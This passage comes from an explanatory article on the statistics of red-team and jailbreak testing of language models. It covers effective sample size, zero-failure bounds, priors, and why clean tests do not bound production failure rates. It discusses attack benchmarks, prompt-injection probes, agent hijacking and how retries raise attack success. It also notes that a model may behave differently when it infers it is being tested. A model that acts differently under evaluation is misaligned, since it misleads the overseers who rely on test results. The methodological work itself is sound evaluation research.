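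The dependence may be weak. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), which used models in place of consumers in marketing experiments, checked for correlation between consecutive calls and found little. But a tester can't detect shared conditions from a single burst of calls, because there is no other burst to compare it with.

### Splitting the variance

Most tests use many prompts and repeat each a few times. The precision of the average failure rate then depends on how much results vary between prompts and between runs of the same prompt.

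Suppose a tester draws *m* prompts at random from a large population of attacks and runs each one *k* times. Prompt *i* has failure probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Across the population, these probabilities have mean *μ* and variance *σ<sub>b</sub>²*, the between-prompt variance. A single run on prompt *i* is a failure with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, so its variance is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). If the runs are independent, the average of *k* runs on that prompt has variance

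$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}$$

The average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) over the population is the within-prompt variance, *σ<sub>w</sub>²*. The law of total variance says that the variance of a prompt's observed rate is the variance of its true rate plus the average noise around it, or *σ<sub>b</sub>²* + *σ<sub>w</sub>²*/*k*. Averaging over *m* independent prompts divides this by *m*:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

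*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for ordinary benchmarks. Adding more prompts reduces both terms, while repeating each prompt more times reduces only the second.

The between-prompt and within-prompt variances always add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*), so a defence's average failure rate fixes their total but not their proportions. The two imaginary defences that each fail 10% of the time are the extremes. All of the variance is between prompts for the defence that always lets the same ten messages through, and within prompts for the one that lets every message through 10% of the time. Running 100 prompts once gives a standard error of 3 percentage points for either defence. Running each prompt ten times reduces this to about 0.9 points for the defence with random failures but leaves it at 3 points for the other.

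Lowering the temperature shifts variance from within prompts to between them. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Greedy decoding raises probabilities above one half to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, so the between-question variance becomes 1/4 and the within-question variance disappears. A single run per question is exactly as precise as before, but repeating the runs no longer improves precision.

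Changing the temperature can change what the tester is measuring. If a guard model gives the label "safe" a 40% probability on every attack, it fails 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and practically never under greedy decoding. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy.

### Effective sample size

The share of the variance that lies between prompts is the within-prompt correlation, usually written *ρ*:

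$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

It is 0 if knowing one verdict on a prompt is no help in predicting the next, and 1 if all runs on a prompt agree. Substituting it into the variance formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{mk}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the variance that *mk* independent trials would have. The factor in brackets, known as the design effect, shows how much the correlation inflates it. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

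$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose 50 prompts are each run 20 times, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. Running each prompt once would have given 50, so the other 950 runs added the equivalent of about five trials. More repeats could not raise the effective sample size above *m*/*ρ*, which is 50/0.9, or about 55.6.

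The table shows other ways of spending the same 1,000 runs, for a defence that fails 10% of the time.

| Prompts × repeats | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 200 × 5 | 217 | 2.0 |
| 100 × 10 | 110 | 2.9 |
| 50 × 20 | 55 | 4.0 |
| 10 × 100 | 11 | 9.0 |

Larsen's greedy runs allow a rough estimate of *ρ* for trained refusal. Two runs on a prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the within-prompt variance is half the share of pairs that disagree. That share was roughly 2.4% to 5.7% for the four models, which Larsen reports refused 78.5% to 92.5% of requests across all temperatures. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a failure gives a correlation of about 0.6 for Qwen 3 8B and between 0.85 and 0.93 for the other three. The real values are probably somewhat higher, because this estimate also counts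 scoring errors and changes between partial and full compliance as disagreement.

The correlation depends on how consistent the system is and on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out for AI agents. A test set that mixes hopeless attacks with very strong ones will therefore produce a high correlation for almost any defence.

This assumes that the prompts represent a wider population of attacks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a tester cares only about the 50 prompts in the set, differences between them are not a source of error, and the variance is *σ<sub>w</sub>²*/(*mk*). The standard error for 50 prompts and 20 repeats is then 0.3 percentage points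 instead of 4.0. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives 0.9 points, which is wrong both for these 50 prompts and for the wider population.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same double error in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

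### When repeats are worth the cost

For a fixed number of runs, one run per prompt always gives the most precise average, unless *ρ* is exactly zero. But a good attack prompt may take a specialist an hour to write, while running it again costs almost nothing. If a new prompt costs *c<sub>p</sub>* and a run costs *c<sub>g</sub>*, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

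If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.9, the variance between those runs is one ninth of the variance between prompts. If a prompt costs $20 and a scored run costs 5 cents, the best number of runs per prompt is about seven. Two runs per prompt beat one only when a new prompt costs more than 18 times as much as a run, so if a program can generate new prompts for the price of a run, one run per prompt is best.

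Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for their median model. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little noise to average out. Their figures come from programming tasks with some random sampling, and they warn that cached answers or changes to the service over time would violate the assumption that runs are independent.

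Besides improving precision, repeated runs let a tester separate the variance between runs from the variance between prompts, which is impossible with one run per prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a useful estimate of the split.

### Similar prompts

Results can also be correlated across prompts. Attack sets often contain many variations on one trick, and a defence that stops one variation will probably stop the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten.

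The formula for the effective sample size still applies if *m* is the number of templates and *k* the number of variants of each, but it requires knowing which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian hierarchical framework that groups prompts by their text. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then groups nearby prompts. Each group has a single success probability with a uniform prior, and the overall rate is the plain average across groups. The framework averages over many possible numbers of groups, giving more weight to those that fit the results better.

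Llewellyn and colleagues tested the framework on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for probing language models. One set tests prompt injection, using instructions buried in other text. They ran each set 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, at a temperature of 0.75. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The framework also predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less average error than the simple average did.

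How the prompts are grouped can change which model looks safer. One set of attacks tries to make the model output control codes that a terminal would act on. The simple average gave success rates of 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With one type of embedding, the framework gave 26% and 24%. When the prompts were grouped by hand, the rates were 20% and 23%, so Mamba looked safer. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that strict groups may not suit this set, since it isn't clear which of its prompts are independent.

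The framework's intervals also need careful interpretation. For Mamba on this set, the interval was 24% to 28%, much narrower than the 22% to 40% from the simple average, even though the framework assumes fewer independent prompts. It can be narrower because it describes the average over the groups in the test, using 25 runs of every prompt, and doesn't account for kinds of attack that the test left out. Giving every group equal weight also changes what the average measures, because a trick with one prompt counts as much as a trick with fifty.

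### Mean, any failure and every failure

Three common ways to summarise *k* runs per prompt measure different things and can give very different numbers for the same runs. The table applies them to the two imaginary defences that each fail 10% of the time, using ten runs per message.

| Summary | What it estimates | Same ten messages always get through | Every message has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
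| Mean failure rate | average of *p* | 10% | 10% |
| Any failure in *k* runs | average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> | 10% | 65% |
| Failure in all *k* runs | average of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> | 10% | practically 0% |

The mean measures how many single attempts get through and is the natural figure for comparing two defences under ordinary use. The any-failure rate matters when attackers can retry. The all-failure rate covers the messages that get through every time. An attacker with only one chance would look for these messages, and a developer can reproduce them reliably.

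The any-failure rate minus the all-failure rate is the flip rate, the share of messages with mixed verdicts. A report that gives all three summaries therefore also shows how repeatable the defence is. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on planning problems, reports the equivalent figures for three runs per task: the average pass rate, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time.

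The expected value of the mean doesn't depend on the number of repeats, *k*. The any-failure rate, like the flip rate, can only rise as *k* grows, but a tester who has kept the individual verdicts can convert it to a smaller *k*. If a message got through in two of ten runs, 196 of the 252 ways of choosing five of those runs include at least one failure, so the any-failure rate for five runs is 78%. Converting from five runs to ten would require assumptions about unobserved verdicts.

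In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to hijack an agent based on the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using five malicious tasks such as sending a phishing email. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 20% failure rate after 25 attempts therefore suggests that the attacks differed widely in how often they worked, and that some rarely or never did.

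## What does a test with zero failures show?

When a defence blocks every attack in a test, its observed failure rate is 0%. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero whether the test had ten attacks or ten thousand, even though the larger test is stronger evidence. Doctors have the same problem when they estimate the risk of a side effect that no patient has had yet, and much of the statistics for it comes from medicine.

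### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a defence fails on an attack drawn at random from some population of attacks. If a test consists of *n* independent draws, the chance that the defence blocks all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

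At any failure rate above *p<sub>u</sub>*, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p<sub>u</sub>*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this approximation, known as the rule of three, in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995). They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because of an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the rule gave upper bounds on the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

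| Attacks, all blocked | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it conservative. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Some software instead reports a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors at the lower end, even though no failure rate can be below zero. The upper end of that interval is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.71% for 520 attacks. All these figures assume that the scorer catches every failure.

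### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes the method rather than any one result. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2017) explains that if researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. So 300 blocked attacks don't establish a 95% probability that the defence fails less than 1% of the time.

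Imagine 1,000 defences, of which 990 fail on 1.2% of attacks and ten fail on 0.1%. A tester tries 300 attacks on each. On average, about 27 of the weaker defences and seven of the stronger ones will show no failures. All 34 get an upper bound of 1.0%, which is wrong for the 27 weaker ones, or about four in five. The method's guarantee still holds across all 1,000 tests, because even one failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, which is above both true failure rates. The bound is therefore wrong in only 2.7% of the tests.

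The 95% therefore applies to all tests together and may not hold for the clean ones alone. The proportion of clean tests that come from weak defences depends on how common weak defences were to begin with, which the test can't measure.

### Why the bound is not an estimate

A defence that blocks all 50 attacks in a test has an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate, and one that blocks all 520 has a bound of 0.57%. The bounds differ only because the second defence was tested more, so they do not suggest that it is ten times as good. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series has a higher bound than a large one even if the operation is equally safe.

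In practice, people use the bound as an estimate. Regulatory guidance on drug safety recommends the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects that doctors reported only after the trials ended. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, a tester might run 100 attacks in each of ten categories and see no failures. Each category has a bound of 3.0%, so the average of the bounds is also 3.0%. But the 1,000 attacks together give a bound of 0.3% for the average failure rate across the categories.

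A high figure isn't always the cautious choice either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a blood test for rare metabolic disorders given to Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby in the programme to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test raised false alarms, and it had never raised one before.

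The chance that she had the disorder is below 2% if the false-alarm rate is 3 in 13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, and 100% if it is zero, the observed rate. Winkler and colleagues combined the results with medical experts' knowledge of the test and estimated the chance at 5.3%. Using the upper bound may seem cautious, but it would have made the illness look much less likely than it was.

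### How often a flawed defence passes

The formula (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> also gives the chance that a defence with a known failure rate will pass a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the false-certification probability and calculates it for a range of failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 attacks | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
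|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, one of the two sets of harmful requests that Larsen used, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass it 59.4% of the time. It would pass StrongREJECT, a similar set of 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. Bringing its chance of passing below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and bringing it below 1% takes about 4,600. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

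The existing sets are large enough to detect more common failures. A model that fails on one request in 100 has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Kaur calculated these figures from the sizes of the sets and from assumed failure rates, without testing any models.

The 59.4% is the chance that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the test. The term "false certification" is easily misread as the chance that a model which has passed has this failure rate. That chance also depends on how plausible the rate was before the test.

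Veterinary authorities have a similar problem when they declare an animal population free from an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal, which is impractical for a large population. The number of animals is still finite, whereas nobody can list every possible attack on a language model.

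Comparing two defences takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one. According to Kaur, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,700 prompts for each defence. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the probability of detecting that drop is only about 23%, even though 520 prompts can be enough to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of requests.

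### Common failures and rare ones

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

Kaur applies this to a clean test of 520 prompts, comparing failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A defence with the higher rate passes 59.4% of the time, and one with the lower rate passes 77.1%. The likelihood ratio is 59.4/77.1, or 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a pass lowers the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

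The result is very different when the two possible failure rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The chances of passing are 0.54% and 7.4%, a likelihood ratio of 0.073, so passing lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. The next table repeats the calculation for a third pair of rates and adds the result of a test with exactly one failure.

| Failure rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
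|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, a single failure makes the higher rate less likely, because 520 attacks should produce about five failures at a rate of 1 in 100 but only two or three at 1 in 200. In the other rows, any failure is fairly surprising, so it counts in favour of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that for a test of this size, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 1 in 750. At higher failure rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure.

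The numbers partly reflect Kaur's choice to compare each failure rate with half of itself. Comparing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a perfect defence, which would pass every time, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.594 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 37%. No other comparison can lower it further, because no defence can pass more than 100% of the time. A clean test of this size is therefore weak evidence against rare failures, whichever comparison is used. A single failure, however, would rule out a perfect defence.

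Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit on test size. For failure rates below about 1 in 72,000, even a test of that size with zero failures would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Better attacks can also provide stronger evidence than more attacks. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign in which skilled people keep adapting their attack. Such a campaign would break a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, so if one campaign fails, the odds that the defence is weak fall by a factor of nine. A tester using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a defence's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

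The 90% and 10% are invented, and real values are hard to obtain because the team would have to try its campaign on defences already known to be weak or strong. A campaign that broke 90% of both kinds would have a high success rate, but its outcome would not help to tell them apart. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a trial. If an attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, they count as one trial.

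### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the failure rate is below a given value, which is what people often think a confidence bound does. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* blocks. A test of *n* attacks with no failures raises the second parameter to *b* + *n*.

With a uniform prior, where both parameters are 1, the 95% upper limit is

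$$1 - 0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

This is the exact bound for a test with one more attack, so the two approaches give almost the same number. That agreement depends on the uniform prior, and Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral priors give quite different answers. One common alternative sets both parameters to 0.5, which lowers the limit by about a third. As the parameters approach zero, so does the limit, however short the test.

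The table shows the effect of five priors on a clean test of 520 attacks.

| Prior (*a*, *b*) | Average failure rate before the test | Average after the test | 95% upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform) | 50% | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| 1, 9 | 10% | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| 10, 90 | 10% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1, 999 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.20% |

The priors with parameters (1, 9) and (10, 90) both have an average of 10%, but their upper limits differ by a factor of more than four. The weaker prior, (1, 9), is equivalent to one failure in ten earlier runs, which the test's 520 blocks easily outweigh. The stronger prior is equivalent to ten failures in 100 runs, which still raise the upper limit after the test. In the last row, the prior contributes the equivalent of 999 blocks, nearly twice as many as the test.

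Winkler and colleagues think researchers should use their prior knowledge rather than assume they have none. In an example they discuss from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a radiological contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk.

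Few doctors would consider a risk that high plausible for a similar product. Winkler and colleagues therefore chose a prior whose average was the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, the average was 0.022% and the upper limit was 0.11%. They also tried much weaker and much stronger priors with the same average, and the upper limit never exceeded 0.4%.

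This approach is harder to justify for a security control. The risk of an older drug is a reasonable guide to the risk of a similar new one, but attackers look for whatever the old tests missed. The developer also has an interest in choosing a favourable prior. Nobody can improve the exact bound by assuming a low failure rate, and readers who disagree about the prior can apply their own to the raw counts.

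The prior also affects how large a test needs to be. Kaur considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and regards only the lower rate as acceptable. It would need to see 9,204 prompts without a failure to justify a release. If it had initially given the higher rate only a 10% probability, it would need about 4,800 by the same formula.

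### Repeats do not count as new attacks

So far, *n* has been the number of independent attacks. Many tests run a smaller number of prompts repeatedly, so it is unclear whether *n* should be the number of prompts or the number of runs. If a defence blocks 50 prompts 20 times each, setting *n* to the 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.3%, while setting it to the 50 prompts gives 5.8%.

The right value depends on the correlation between runs of the same prompt, which also determines the effective sample size. But a test with zero failures gives no information about this correlation. All the runs have the same result, so the variance is zero both between prompts and within them, and the formula for the correlation divides zero by zero.

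Official statisticians have the same difficulty with surveys in which related people give similar answers. Under the standards by Parker and colleagues, when nobody in the sample has the condition being measured, analysts should use the actual number of people and flag the result for review by a statistician. Applying the same rule to a security test, by using the actual number of runs, would give the most optimistic answer possible.

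The number of distinct prompts is the cautious choice of sample size. A defence can't be more likely to block all 20 runs of a prompt than to block the first, so if the average failure rate is *μ* and the test has *m* independent prompts, the chance of zero failures is at most (1 − *μ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the exact bound with *m* in place of *n*, which holds however strongly the repeats are correlated.

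| 1,000 clean runs | Bound if all runs are independent | Bound from the number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts × 1 run | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 200 prompts × 5 runs | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 50 prompts × 20 runs | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 prompts × 100 runs | 0.3% | 26% |

Testers can estimate the correlation from an earlier test that had some failures. For such cases, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.9, the model gives a bound of about 4.3% for 50 prompts with 20 runs each. The 950 runs after the first for each prompt lower the bound by only 1.5 percentage points.

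Published reports don't always give the figures needed for these calculations. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses each. On four of the prompts, the model gave at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

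Repeats support a claim about a single prompt. If a tester sends one prompt 1,000 times under independent conditions and the defence always blocks it, the 0.3% bound on the failure probability applies only to that prompt. With only a few repeats, the bound for each prompt is very high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, and for several models a large majority of the prompts had no failures. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63% on that prompt.

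Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many apparently safe prompts fail later. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B five times on each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set based on laws and company policies. The model had no failures on 4,923 of them. In 150 separate runs of each prompt, it failed at least once on 790 of those 4,923 (16.0%). For a smaller Gemma model, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

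The overall failure rate rose only from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma. Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to measure the average failure rate over thousands of prompts, but not to identify the individual prompts that could fail. The temperature was 0.2, so random sampling contributed to these results, and fewer prompts might have failed under greedy decoding.

Scoring errors may also have contributed. The scorer's labels matched a human reader's on only 80% of 200 sampled responses. Over 150 runs, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run would flag about 14% of harmless prompts at least once. But the same scorer flagged only 3.8% of the clean prompts for Gemma, so random false alarms probably don't explain most of Qwen's 16%, unless Qwen's replies were harder to score.

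### Similar prompts

Even a bound calculated from the number of distinct prompts can be too optimistic, because it assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. Broadwater and Broadwater found evidence that similar prompts tend to fail together. They ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs by their similarity to prompts that had failed. The most similar tenth contained 2.4 times as many later failures as a random tenth would have for Qwen, and 1.7 times as many for Gemma.

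Kaur shows that if prompts come in families of 25, a correlation of only 0.1 within each family reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts of a set like AdvBench would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and a test with no failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this use of the effective sample size as an approximation, and a test with no failures can't reveal the correlation within families or between repeats.

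The most cautious count is therefore the number of independent families. If all 520 prompts came from 20 templates, and the defence always treats variants of a template alike, the test contains only 20 independent attacks and the upper bound is 14%.

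## Why does a clean test not bound the failure rate in production?

A statistical bound on the failure rate calculated from a test applies to production only if the production attacks come from the same population as the test attacks, in the same proportions, and the defence runs under the same serving conditions. The test cannot show whether this is true, and it rarely is for a defence that faces real attackers.

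Let *f*(*x*, *c*) again be 1 if the defence fails on input *x* under serving conditions *c*, and 0 if it blocks. The failure rate in production is

$$R = \sum_{x,c} P(x,c)\, f(x,c)$$

where *P*(*x*, *c*) is the share of production attacks that use input *x* and arrive under conditions *c*. A test estimates the same sum with different weights, *Q*(*x*, *c*), which depend on the tester's choice of prompts and on when and where the test runs. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no upper limit on the production rate unless the tester assumes some link between the two sets of inputs, and the same argument covers serving conditions. Suppose a guard model misses every attack written in Welsh. It can pass an English test of any length, and if most real attackers write in Welsh, it will fail most of the time.

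A clean test can still bound the production failure rate if we assume a limit on how much production differs from the test. If no combination of input and conditions is more than *K* times as common in production as in the test, the production failure rate is at most *K* times the test's. For example, if *K* is 10, a clean test of 520 independent attacks with an upper bound of 0.57% gives an upper bound of 5.7% in production.

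If production includes kinds of attack that the test left out, no value of *K* is large enough. The tester can still calculate a bound by assuming that the defence fails against every attack of an untested kind. If 5% of production attacks are of untested kinds and the other 95% match the test, the bound is 95% × 0.57% + 5%, or about 5.5%. Nearly all of this bound comes from the untested 5%, so a longer test of the same kind would barely lower it.

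Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, so this difference is expected. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Kaur also warns that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested, which would make the test itself a serving condition that production lacks.

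### Volume

A defence that fails on 0.1% of attacks has about a 90% chance of stopping all 100 attacks in a test. If it then faces 100,000 attacks of the same kind in production, it will let about 100 through. This is consistent with the test result, because stopping all 100 attacks does not show that the failure rate is zero. It only puts an upper bound of 3.0% on the rate, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in production.

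Multiplying the failure rate by the number of attacks gives the correct expected number of failures, even if the failures are correlated. Correlation affects how the failures are spread over time. If a defence fails only under one rare server configuration, months could pass without a failure before hundreds occur in an afternoon. The calculation also uses the number of attacks, not the number of messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a billion messages contain 100,000 attacks.

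*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 study by Broadwater, makes this calculation from measured rates. Broadwater ran 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0 on Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The table gives the expected number of failures in 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

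| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful reply, or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or an incoherent reply | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

The result for GPT-OSS 20B varies by a factor of six depending on how failure is defined. The forecasts also apply only to a service whose users send prompts like these 90, of which Broadwater took five from each of 18 categories of risk.

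With three runs per prompt, the two models had looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that short tests miss differences that show up in repeated runs. But under the same scoring rule, the labels from the 100 runs would give scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Extra runs alone should not lower the average that much, so most of the drop probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in the scoring.

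### Retries

Defences with the same average failure rate on a single run can differ greatly in how much an attacker gains by retrying. The table shows the two extremes described earlier and an intermediate case. All three now have an average failure rate of 1%, and attempts on each input are independent.

| How the failures are distributed | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
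| Every input gets through 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% of inputs get through 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1% of inputs always get through, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average failure probability, retries help the attacker most when that probability is the same for every input, so the 63% is the worst case for a defence with this average. At temperature 0, retries sent in a burst may also all run under the same server conditions and so amount to only one attempt, although an attacker can spread them over a day.

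Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how uneven real models are. They sent each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five models with downloadable weights, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy run | 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
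|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Of the 313 requests sent to Llama 3.1 8B, 26% never received a harmful reply in 10,000 runs. If every request had a 1.6% chance of a harmful reply, all of them would have received one long before the last run. Each request in that 26% probably fails less than 0.03% of the time, so others must fail far more often to produce the overall rate of 1.6%. For Olmo 3 7B, 82% of the requests never received a harmful reply.

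The two columns use different temperatures, so retries alone don't account for the increase. False alarms also accumulate over so many runs, but the scorer flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its false-alarm rate on Olmo's replies can't have been much above one in 50,000. Unless Llama 3.1 8B's replies were harder to score, false alarms would explain only a minority of the requests flagged for that model.

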